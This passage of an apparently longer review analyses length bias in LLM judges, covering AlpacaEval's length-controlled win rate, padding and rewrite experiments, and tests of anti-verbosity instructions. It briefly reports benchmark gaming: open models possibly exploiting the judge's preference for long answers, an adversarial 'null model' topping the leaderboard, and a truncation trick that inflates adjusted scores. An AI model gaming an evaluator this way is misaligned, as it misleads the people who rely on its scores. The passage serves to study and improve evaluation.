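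The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability, with 0 mapped to 0.5. The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, captures the general difference between the two models. In the second term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the weight given to length. Because tanh flattens out for large differences, each further increase in the length difference has less effect. The third term accounts for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline.

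The team first estimated the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction from all the models together. It then fitted the other terms separately for each model, so that a new entry on the leaderboard doesn't change anyone else's score. To get the length-controlled win rate, it set the length difference to zero and averaged over the instructions:

$$W_{LC} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)\right]$$

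For example, a hypothetical model might be exactly as good as the baseline, with a length weight of 1 and answers that are always one standard deviation longer. Its length term is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, so its predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.76)$, or about 68%. The adjustment sets the length difference to zero, which removes the 18-point lead due to length and lowers the predicted win rate to 50%.

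The result still behaves like a win rate. A baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 60% against another, the second scores 40% against the first. Dividing a score by answer length would not guarantee either property.

### Evidence that the adjustment helped

The adjustment made the leaderboard much less sensitive to verbose and concise prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across models, the standard deviation between the three prompts, relative to the average, fell from 25% to 10%. The concise prompt still lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by about 8 points after adjustment. Either the regression corrected too little or the short answers were somewhat worse.

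Dubois and colleagues also compared the leaderboard with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging, but the comparison used only 38 models, and a bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers also acknowledge that style may sway Arena voters, so a high correlation with their votes does not show that the leaderboard is free from bias.

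The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were about half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places in the rankings. Several open models whose answers were longer than GPT-4 Turbo's each lost 8 places. The researchers consider this consistent with some open models having exploited the judge's preference for length, although a model could also have become wordy for other reasons.

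Length control also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's weak answers down to a few characters and leave its best ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. Adding a penalty to keep the length weight small made the regression attribute poor performance to the model first, and only then to length. This reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

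### What the adjustment leaves alone and what it may remove

Length control adjusts the score after the judge has given its verdicts. The judge sees the same prompt and answers, and prefers the longer answer just as often as before. Because length control adds no instruction, its instruction effect is zero. This may not matter for a leaderboard, but it matters a lot for training, because a developer who uses the same judge to label pairs of answers gets uncorrected verdicts. The researchers suggest that their method could be adapted to training, but the published win rates don't include that adaptation.

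The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. If a model writes longer answers because it checks edge cases in code or mentions side effects in medical advice, the judge may prefer those answers for that reason. The regression captures only that the model tends to win when its answers are longer, so it assigns some of that advantage to $\phi_{m,b}$, and setting the length difference to zero removes it. This step assumes that length could change while the content stayed the same, which is reasonable for padding but much less so for information that needs the space.

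A wordy answer as long as the baseline's receives no correction, however much of it is filler, because the regression measures length relative to another answer and doesn't measure verbosity. Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length comparison as a simplifying assumption, and note that they tested the method only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions with one judge prompt.

### The leaderboard since 2024

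According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a page by a software vendor, the official AlpacaEval leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024 and includes no frontier model from 2025 or 2026. The developers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but its scores aren't comparable with the published ones, which come from a different judge. The top entry, with a length-controlled win rate of 86.46%, is an adversarial "null model" built to show that the benchmark can be gamed. The best ordinary entry has 78.54%.

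AlpacaEval is still in use. The version in the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, *alpaca eval*, uses GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge and reports only the raw win rate, which is not adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers.

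## Experiments that separate padding from added information

A judge that keeps picking longer answers may be responding to their length or to the information that usually comes with it. Only the first violates an instruction to ignore length, because most rubrics count information as part of quality. A conciseness criterion is stricter, because a judge can also violate it by rewarding facts the user didn't need. To separate length from information, researchers rewrite answers so that one changes while the other stays roughly fixed.

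### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that a judge's view of an answer has two parts. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and usually grows with length. For an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$, they write

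$$Q_e(z|x) \propto D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)$$

where $Q_e$ is quality as judge $e$ sees it, $D_e$ is desirability (defined as the probability that the judge accepts the answer) and $H_e$ is information mass. They measure $H_e$ by conditional entropy, which in general is the uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. Here it should be higher for a varied answer than for a repetitive one.

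The experiments use AlpacaEval's instructions and five other question sets. GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge, as in AlpacaEval 2.0, and it also wrote the new answers under various prompts. The AlpacaEval figures below come from the paper's first version, *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (2024).

| GPT-4 Turbo's new answer | Win rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 0.57 |
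| Asked to reason soundly | 53.9% | 0.57 |
| Ordinary answer pasted three times | 12.7% | 0.57 |
| Filled with broad, unrelated details | 11.9% | 0.58 |
| Illogical | 3.5% | 0.59 |
| Concise | 16.0% | 0.48 |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 0.59 |

Pasting the same answer three times is the most direct test of length, because it triples the length without adding information. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the pasted answer 12.7% of the time on AlpacaEval, and between 7.1% and 17.7% across the six question sets. If ties were rare, 12.7% means a signed length score of about −0.75, which is too low for a neutrality instruction but fairly close to the target for a conciseness criterion. This is consistent with GPT-4's low failure rate on the repetitive lists in MT-Bench. But three identical copies look like a malfunction, and a judge could reject them while still rewarding subtler filler.

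The answers with unrelated details do not test the effect of length, although the paper labels them "verbose". According to the paper's first version, the researchers kept every type of answer except the pasted one close to the ordinary length in this experiment. The low win rate therefore shows that GPT-4 Turbo penalised irrelevant material when it replaced relevant material.

In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues asked for concise or detailed answers without mentioning any other quality. Concise answers won 8.8% to 22.2% of comparisons across the six sets, and detailed answers won 56.2% to 76.8%. They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information.

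The judge probably had no neutrality instruction in these experiments, since they follow AlpacaEval's set-up, whose known prompts contain none.

### How well the split holds up

The entropy measure is too coarse to support the whole conclusion. The researchers treat the illogical answers as having about as much information as the ordinary ones, and the detailed answers as having more, yet both have an entropy only 0.02 higher than the ordinary answers. So the entropy figures can't show that information rather than length raised the win rate from 50.0% to 65.8%. The concise answers differ more clearly in entropy, by 0.09, but they are also shorter.

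Desirability also has no measure of its own. When the pasted answers lost, the researchers attributed this to repetition damaging their consistency. That's plausible, but they could attribute any loss to desirability if information doesn't explain it. The first version of the paper multiplies desirability by information mass, and the later version adds them. Under multiplication, extra information does nothing for an answer with no desirability, while under addition it helps that answer as much as it helps a good one. The two experiments don't settle which formula is right, since both predict that a judge will prefer a more desirable answer and a more informative one.

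Another set of answers, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote to fit specified word ranges, shows how the preference changes with length. The baseline answers averaged 364 words.

| Requested length | Average words | Entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 words | 146 | 0.51 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 words | 355 | 0.58 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 words | 541 | 0.60 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 words | 708 | 0.62 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 words | 913 | 0.63 | 67.0% |

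The win rate fell slightly in the last band although entropy kept rising. Hu and colleagues again suggest a loss of consistency, but GPT-4 Turbo may have penalized the answers because 900 words was too long for the question.

These answers also serve as baselines in AdapAlpaca, the researchers' alternative to length-controlled win rates. AdapAlpaca compares each answer with a baseline from the same 200-word band. With this matching, the win rate of the detailed answers fell from 65.8% to 55.4%, so about two-thirds of their lead depended on having a shorter opponent. The win rate of the concise answers rose from 16.0% to 28.4%. Some difference in length probably remained, because answers of 40 and 190 words fall in the same band.

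The matching also reduced the apparent benefit of training on preferences. The researchers tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training made answers longer. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval but 3.2 points on AdapAlpaca, and the 70-billion-parameter model's by 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement remained after matching, which suggests that the training did more than make answers longer.

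### More information than the question needs

People also preferred the detailed answers. Hu and colleagues recruited 25 technology professionals and researchers who knew language models well, and five of them compared each pair. They chose the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8% of the time, while GPT-4 Turbo chose them 65.8% and 16.0% of the time. Both gaps are about 50 points, so GPT-4 Turbo did not favor detail more strongly than these people did. The length-controlled win rate for the concise answers was 35.2%, much further from the human figure than the raw rate was.

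In one of the paper's examples, the task is to decide whether a tweet that calls someone an idiot is offensive. GPT-4 Turbo preferred an answer of roughly 600 words to one of roughly 200, but the human evaluators preferred the shorter one. The researchers call the longer answer redundant and say such a simple question did not warrant it.

Under a neutrality instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's choice might be defensible if the longer answer really did contain more relevant analysis. Under a conciseness criterion, it is hard to defend. Entropy can't distinguish these cases, because it measures how much information a text contains, not how much the user needs. It would help to split information mass into two parts:

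$$H = H_{\text{needed}} + H_{\text{surplus}}$$

A judge told to be neutral about length can reward both needed and surplus information, but a conciseness criterion requires it to reward the first and penalise the second. A good test would use pairs in which the longer answer adds true, on-topic facts that nobody asked for. The detailed answers in this study probably contain both kinds of information, so their high win rate does not show how GPT-4 Turbo treats the surplus.

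### Lengthening one answer in a pair

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tried to add length without adding information. Their framework, CALM, tests for twelve biases by altering an answer or a prompt and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. For verbosity, they took 500 mathematics and science questions and had GPT-4 Turbo write a better and a worse answer to each. They then had another model lengthen one of the answers and told it to stay within the original's scope. In the paper's example, the lengthened answer is the worse one.

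The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change:

$$RR = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\mathbb{I}(y^i = \hat{y}^i)$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $y^i$ is the original verdict on question $i$, and $\hat{y}^i$ is the verdict after the change. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 otherwise. The researchers also ran each judge a second time on unaltered answers, which shows how many verdicts change by chance.

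| Judge | Same verdict after lengthening | Same verdict on a plain rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.021 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.952 | 0.999 | 0.047 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.915 | 0.990 | 0.075 |
| GLM-4 | 0.887 | 0.970 | 0.083 |
| ChatGPT | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.098 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.884 | 0.994 | 0.110 |

Lengthening an answer changed between 2% and 11% more verdicts than rerunning the judge did, though the judges tested are now obsolete models. The test used mathematics and science answers and may understate the effect of length. Ye and colleagues found larger biases on a different set of answers, and suggest that the mathematics and science answers differed so much in quality that a bias could seldom reverse the verdict.

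The robustness rate also doesn't record the direction of a change. If a judge already rejects the worse answer and the researchers then lengthen that answer, the verdict can only change in favor of the longer one. A judge that penalizes padding would keep rejecting it and get the same perfect robustness rate as a judge unaffected by length.

Robustness fell as the researchers lengthened answers further, but some judges began to penalize very long answers while others favored them more. A judge can therefore have a positive signed length score with a little padding and a negative one with a lot, and a test at a single length would miss this change.

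When separately asked to identify biases in judging material, Claude 3.5 recognised verbosity every time and GPT-4 Turbo did so 90% of the time. Claude's verdicts still changed in about 5% of the lengthened pairs, so failure to notice padding probably doesn't fully explain the changes. The high recognition rates give some reason to hope that an instruction could help, since a judge must recognise padding to follow a rule about it.

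The verbosity test can't confirm that hope, because it used the same prompt throughout. Ye and colleagues adapted the prompt from two earlier papers, including one by Zheng and colleagues, whose pairwise prompt tells the judge to ignore length. If the adapted version kept that sentence, these changes occurred despite the instruction.

### Judges that reason before they answer

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares judges with and without explicit reasoning, which is text a model generates before its verdict. It tested small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The verbosity test used a similar rewrite, in which another model made the rejected response wordier in pairs with a verifiable answer. Switching to that response is a mistake under almost any rubric.

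The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 73.9% consistency without reasoning and 83.5% with it. Consistency appears to mean the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the rewrite. With reasoning, it rose from 59.5% to 71.9% on Chat Hard, a category of subtle comparisons, and from 88.3% to 95.1% on reasoning problems.

The judge's average consistency was lowest for verbosity among the six biases in the study, but this comparison is slightly unfair because the other averages include two additional categories, on which the judge was usually more consistent. On Chat Hard and reasoning problems alone, its consistency when the order of the answers was swapped was 74.6% without reasoning and 88.2% with it. Verbosity and answer order therefore affected the judge about equally when it did not use reasoning.

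Some of the changed verdicts must be noise, since the models sampled their output with some randomness. The study reports no plain rerun to measure that noise, but another of its tests gives a rough idea of its size. When the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter, consistency on Chat Hard was 84.1% without reasoning and 89.1% with it. Wordiness lowered consistency by a further 25 percentage points without reasoning and 17 with it. Reasoning seems to have made the judge less susceptible to added words, though far from immune.

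The prompt was the same with and without reasoning, so the improvement came from reasoning, together with a small change in sampling settings. Jayarao and colleagues describe the baseline prompt as containing only the user's instruction and the two responses. This suggests it had no rule about length, but the description is too brief to be certain.

### Informative answers that are wrong

In all these studies, more information is at worst unnecessary. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* examines judges that prefer the more informative answer to a question about an image, even when that answer is false. In one example, the judge compares two answers to a question about a park's name. One correctly says that the image doesn't show the name, and the other invents a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the invented name, although the same model, when asked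 the question directly, replies that the name can't be determined.

To measure this preference, the researchers had GPT-4o choose the more informative answer in each pair from the text alone. The prompt counted unnecessary detail against an answer, so longer answers did not automatically count as more informative. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 91% of sampled pairs from one benchmark and 94% from the other. The researchers then compared each judge's accuracy when humans preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy when humans preferred the less informative one, and repeated the comparison for length.

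| Judge | Accuracy, more informative answer is better | Accuracy, more informative answer is worse | Informativeness gap | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 19.3 |

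GPT-4o chose the more informative answer 85.3% of the time when that answer was better and 73.7% of the time when it was worse, so whether the answer was right had little influence on the verdict. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

The length gap is closely related to the signed length score. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer with probability $p_1$ when it is better and $p_2$ when it is worse. If there are no ties, its accuracies are $p_1$ and $1 - p_2$, so the gap is

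$$p_1 - (1 - p_2) = p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

This equals the signed length score on a set with equal numbers of each kind of pair, so GPT-4o's length gap of 32.9 points corresponds to a score of about +0.33 on such a set.

To separate informativeness from length, the researchers had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair with repetition or wordiness but no new information. They kept only the pairs whose answers were then within five words of each other in length. Most of the preference for informative answers remained in these pairs. The informativeness gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama, and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini.

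The researchers go further and call informativeness bias the root cause of length bias, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They would need to equalise informativeness and see whether the preference for length disappeared. The fall in the gap may even be evidence that length itself influences the judge, because padding the less informative answer apparently won it some verdicts. Part of the fall could also come from discarding pairs that the rewrite failed to equalise.

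The paper includes the prompt for its proposed remedy, BIRCH, but not the one for the baseline judge. In BIRCH, the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges them into a reference, and then compares the originals with it. The judge is instructed to ignore length, but also to consider depth and level of detail. GPT-4o's length gap fell from 32.9 points to 20.3 under BIRCH. This reduction can't be credited to the instruction about length, because BIRCH also gives the judge a corrected reference.

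A simpler method, in which the judge first writes its own answer and uses it as the reference, reduced GPT-4o's length gap further, to 16.9 points. But overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1%, because the judge began rejecting correct details that its own answer had left out.

### Translation judges that mark longer text down

In translation, automatic evaluators can have the opposite bias. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, studied four systems that score a translation without a reference translation. Two were prompted Gemini 2.5 judges. The other two, MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi, are trained on human ratings to output a number, so they resemble reward models more than judges.

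The researchers took professionally corrected translations in ten languages, which they treated as free of errors, and extended each passage from one segment to five consecutive segments of the same document. Every system gave the longer passages lower scores. On a 100-point scale, one Gemini judge's scores dropped by 1.7 to 5.3 points and the other's by 1.8 to 8.5, depending on the language. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points, so the largest drop equals about two minor errors. The researchers argue that missed errors, though more likely in longer passages, can't account for drops of that size.

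This experiment lengthened the source text along with the translation, so it doesn't show that a judge prefers the shorter of two translations of the same text. A second experiment created such pairs by having a model rephrase each translation, and two bilingual raters confirmed that the quality was unchanged. MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi preferred the shorter version in 50.4% to 60.4% of cases on average, depending on the system and the direction of translation. The researchers did not run this test on the Gemini judges, so it is not evidence about prompted judges.

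The cause is clearer for the trained systems. Long translations without errors are rare in the training data of MetricX-24 QE, so the model learned to associate length with errors. Training it to predict errors per unit of length reduced the bias. The scarcity of such examples doesn't explain the bias in the Gemini judges, which the researchers used without training them on this data.

The prompt for the directly prompted Gemini judge doesn't mention length, but it lists "addition" among the errors to find. Each reported error lowers the score, and nothing in the prompt lets extra text raise it. The pairwise prompt from MT-Bench includes depth and level of detail among its criteria, which longer answers can more easily satisfy. A rubric's other instructions may therefore push a judge towards longer or shorter text, whether or not the rubric includes a rule about length. The comparison is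 only suggestive, because translation differs from open-ended questions in many other ways, and both Gemini judges were looking for errors.

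## Experiments that change the judge's instructions

Padding tests and controlled rewrites change the answers and keep the judge's prompt fixed. Measuring the effect of an instruction not to reward length requires keeping the answers fixed and changing only that instruction. Such tests are hard to find, though some may exist in the appendices of papers on other subjects. Most work on length bias includes the instruction in every run, omits it from every run, or changes several parts of the prompt at once.

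### How to isolate the wording

An alternative to adding or removing a rule about length is to reverse the criterion: one prompt tells the judge to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers, and the other tells it to prefer the longer. The two signed length scores then give two useful numbers:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{told longer}} - S_{\text{told shorter}}}{2} \qquad B = \frac{S_{\text{told longer}} + S_{\text{told shorter}}}{2}$$

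$R$ measures how much the wording changes the judge's preference for length, and $B$ measures the preference that remains regardless of wording. A judge that perfectly follows both the prompt to prefer longer answers and the prompt to prefer shorter ones has $R = 1$ and $B = 0$. A judge that scores +0.9 under the first prompt and −0.3 under the second has $R = 0.6$ and $B = +0.3$, so it responds to the wording but still favours longer answers.

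Telling the judge to pick the shorter answer would also help explain why telling it to ignore length fails. A judge that keeps choosing padded answers may not detect the padding, or it may detect it and reward it anyway. If the same judge reliably picks the shorter answer when told to, it can at least identify which answer is longer.

*GRP* (2025) reverses another part of the judge's prompt. It asks for the worse answer instead of the better one and infers the preference by elimination. Only the final question and the label for the verdict change. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved more with this change than a weaker judge did. A length test also needs to keep everything the same except the instruction being tested. However, *GRP* doesn't change the definition of a good answer, so its results aren't evidence about length bias.

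Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scoring scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent" and the criteria stayed the same. A judge that follows the rubric should give the opposite number and mean the same thing by it. The researchers converted the reversed scores back to the original scale and checked how often they matched. They also ran the ordinary rubric twice, because a judge may disagree with itself even when nothing has changed. Their measure is

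$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

where $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the agreement between the two ordinary runs and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the agreement between an ordinary run and the reversed one.

On a set of 1,600 summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated its own score 90.1% of the time but gave a matching score only 65.2% of the time after the reversal, a deficit of about 25 percentage points. GPT-5.4's deficit on the same summaries was about 4 points. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, 30 of the 35 deficits exceeded the researchers' threshold of 2 points. So even recent judges don't always follow a plain statement of what the numbers mean.

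Gemma 4 31B was less faithful than GPT-5.4 once the repeat run is taken into account. Their agreement after the reversal was almost the same, at 80.8% and 81.9%, but Gemma repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time. Its deficit was therefore 17 points, about four times GPT-5.4's.

A test of anti-verbosity wording needs a repeat run for a slightly different reason. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (2024), which studies length bias and the effects of prompt templates, uses the term "flipping noise" for a judge's inconsistency with itself. Suppose a judge reverses its verdict at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The score that a researcher observes is then

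$$S_{\text{observed}} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,S_{\text{true}}$$

With a true score of +0.50, the observed score is +0.45 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and +0.30 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.20. A sentence that made the judge's verdicts noisier without changing its underlying preference could therefore appear to have an instruction effect of −0.15. Running each prompt twice would reveal the added noise.

### A warning before the verdict

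Yin and colleagues probably came closest to testing judges with and without a warning about verbosity bias. The warning made little difference to three judges' accuracy on 500 mathematics items.

| Judge | Mistakes without the warning | Net change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | +6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25 | −3 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 118 | −5 |

The counts come from the published accuracies. Claude's gain would be statistically significant at the 0.05 level only if those six verdicts were the only ones that changed. If seven wrong verdicts had become correct and one correct verdict had become wrong, the p-value would be 0.07. The other two judges' losses would not be significant under any pattern of changes.

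Claude and gpt-oss-120b made few mistakes without the warning about length, so adding it could not have helped them much. Gemma had far more room to improve but did slightly worse with the warning. Many of its 118 mistakes may have been arithmetic errors, which the warning wouldn't fix.

An accuracy of $a$ corresponds roughly to a signed length score of $1 - 2a$, but only if the longer answer was the wrong one in every item. On that assumption, the warning would have moved Claude's score from −0.880 to −0.904, gpt-oss-120b's from −0.900 to −0.888, and Gemma's from −0.528 to −0.508. These instruction effects of about −0.02, +0.01 and +0.02 are negligible on a scale that runs from −1 to +1.

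Still, mathematics items are unlikely to show a large effect. One answer is right and the other is wrong, so a judge that can solve the problem doesn't need a rule about length. The wording of the instructions is most likely to change a verdict when the two answers are equal in quality, and the test set doesn't isolate such pairs. The near-zero effects are good evidence that the warning didn't help judges that are poor at arithmetic, but only weak evidence about how it would affect judgments of padded answers.

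### Telling a judge to disregard conversation length

*Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2025) explicitly claims that instructing a judge to ignore length works. The researchers wanted to find the best way to produce artificial interviews as training data for conversational models. For each of 100 summarised job histories, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each generated one interview by writing the whole conversation from a single prompt and another by having two agents play the interviewer and the candidate.

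GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 then compared the four interviews from each job history in pairs, in both orders. For each comparison, the judge chose the interview less likely to be AI-generated or declared a tie, giving 1,200 verdicts per judge. Because the interviews differed in length, the researchers added a sentence to the judge's prompt: "Do not consider conversation length as a factor."

To check whether the sentence had worked, the researchers sorted the interviews into three ranked bands by wins minus losses, then used ordinal logistic regression to test whether length predicted the band. With both judges, longer interviews ranked slightly lower. The effect was statistically significant, but the researchers call it minimal. They found a stronger effect for average utterance length, with longer utterances predicting a higher rank.

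De Baer and colleagues conclude that asking a judge to ignore length effectively counters its natural tendency to favour longer text, though they acknowledge that the length of individual utterances may still matter. Their study doesn't support the claim that the instruction works, because the prompt included it for every reported verdict. Without it, the judges might have shown a large positive effect of length or the same small negative one.

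The researchers assume that the judges would otherwise have favoured longer replies, citing earlier work that includes the study by Hu and colleagues. But in that study GPT-4 Turbo compared answers for quality, and it seems to have favoured longer ones largely because they were more informative. Deciding whether a person or a machine wrote an interview is a different task, and a long, thorough reply might well look more artificial, so there is no strong reason to expect the same preference.

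The regression may also confound interview length with the method used to generate the interviews. The two-agent method had an overall win rate of 71% with GPT-4o as the judge and 86% with Llama 3.3, against 2% and 3% for the single-prompt method. The methods also produced interviews of different lengths, and De Baer and colleagues don't mention controlling for the method in the regression. If the two-agent interviews happened to be slightly shorter, a judge unaffected by length would still appear to slightly prefer shorter interviews. The effect of utterance length could arise in the same way.

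Together, the two regressions suggest that the winning interviews had fewer utterances, since total length is the number of utterances multiplied by their average length. The judges may have preferred fewer, longer turns, or the more convincing method may simply have produced them.

If the judges did favour long utterances, the wording of their instructions may be part of the reason. "Conversation length" most naturally means the length of the whole interview, so a judge could follow the instruction exactly and still reward long replies. A rule that also mentioned the length of individual replies would have covered this case.

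To settle the matter, De Baer and colleagues needed only to run the same 1,200 comparisons again without the added sentence. Comparing their results with those of the earlier study that supplied the prompt wouldn't be enough, because they also changed the output format and had the judge explain its reasons before deciding.

### Adding reasoning and a rubric

Soumik ran the same judges on the same padded pairs under different prompts. As he describes them, none of the prompts contained wording against verbosity, but the experiment still gives some idea of how much an ordinary change of prompt can shift the preference for length.

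The experiment used 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each, averaging 64 words, and a longer version, averaging 178 words, that was supposed to elaborate without adding facts. Five judges compared the answers between April and June 2025, so the results describe models that are now well behind the best available.

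The plain prompt asked for a verdict with reasoning. A second version required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The combined version kept that analysis and added a rubric with scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth. It also ran every comparison twice, with the answers in opposite positions, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

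| Judge | Plain prompt | With reasoning | Combined | Change, plain to combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | −0.08 |

By signed length score on the 50 expansion pairs, four of the five judges favoured the longer answer more under the combined prompt than under the plain one. GPT-4o and Claude went from roughly neutral to a modest preference for the longer answer.

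Fifty pairs is a small sample. The standard error of a signed length score is

$$SE(S) = \sqrt{\frac{P(\text{longer}) + P(\text{shorter}) - S^2}{n}}$$

which is at most $\sqrt{1/50}$, or about 0.14. With the plain prompt, Llama and Gemini Pro are about three standard errors above zero, so their preference for length is fairly secure. Gemini Flash is less than two above zero. GPT-4o and Claude are both within one standard error of it, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be chance.

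The uncertainty in the changes depends on how many individual verdicts switched. GPT-4o's rise of 0.32 is equivalent to 16 verdicts moving one step towards the longer answer, where a step is from the shorter answer to a tie or from a tie to the longer answer. If exactly 16 verdicts moved one step and nothing else changed, the standard error is about 0.07 and the rise is very unlikely to be chance. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the standard error is about 0.20 and the rise could be chance. The true standard error is presumably between these values. The rises for Llama and Gemini Flash are equivalent to only six steps each. Soumik has released the individual verdicts, so anyone could count the switches.

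Reasoning alone accounts for almost all of GPT-4o's rise (0.30 of 0.32) and most of the rises for Claude and Gemini Flash, but most of Llama's came after the rubric and the position swap were added. The rubric may well have increased the preference for length, since it rewards completeness and reasoning depth, which longer text can easily appear to have, and doesn't mention concision. However, these figures don't separate its effect from that of the position swap. Soumik tested the rubric alone on other data but doesn't report its score on these pairs, and he found that swapping positions by itself moved verbosity scores by as much as 0.16, which is more than any judge changed between the reasoning prompt and the combined one.

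Jayarao and colleagues found, by contrast, that reasoning made small judges less likely to switch to a wordier answer. But the wordier answer in their pairs was worse, and a judge that reasons is more likely to find the mistake. Soumik's pairs usually had no mistake to find, and a judge told to analyse two nearly identical answers step by step may count the extra elaboration in the longer one's favour.

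A drop in ties is another possible explanation. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, Claude declared 98 ties with the plain prompt and only 14 when it had to reason first. If something similar happened on the expansion pairs, reasoning led Claude to choose a winner when a tie was correct. The published scores for these pairs don't separate ties from wins.

The results are also in some doubt because in 16 of the 50 pairs, the rewrite meant to expand the original came out shorter. The longer answer in those pairs is the original, which may contain something the rewrite dropped, so choosing it isn't necessarily a mistake. A judge that chose the longer answer in all 16 and tied on the other 34 would score +0.32, which is higher than Gemini Flash's score with the plain prompt.

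The 25 truncation pairs, in which the complete answer should win, help to rule out a crude preference for short text.

| Judge | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt | With reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 88% |

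Every judge nearly always picked the complete answer. Each pair accounts for 4 percentage points, so the largest changes, for Llama and Gemini Pro, involve three pairs. Gemini Pro's drop under the combined prompt could be due to the rule that counts disagreement between the two orders as a tie. It was also the only judge whose preference for padding fell, but both changes are too small to show that it had started to favour short answers.

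Some of Soumik's summary sentences contradict these tables. He writes that all the models scored below zero on the expansion pairs, but only Claude and GPT-4o did, and only with the plain prompt. He also gives the lowest truncation accuracy as 0.92, although the table has two values of 0.88. These sentences are probably left over from an earlier version of the analysis, in which Soumik confused an answer's position with its length, an error he later corrected. His statement that no strategy systematically reduced verbosity bias across the models does match the table.

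The combined prompt also increased agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench for three of the four judges whose preference for length rose: Claude (58.0% to 69.5%), Gemini Flash (63.5% to 71.0%) and Llama (65.0% to 69.5%). A developer who chose a prompt by its agreement with people would pick the combined one, and might get a judge that rewards padding more. AlpacaEval's developers faced a similar trade-off when they edited their judge's prompt.

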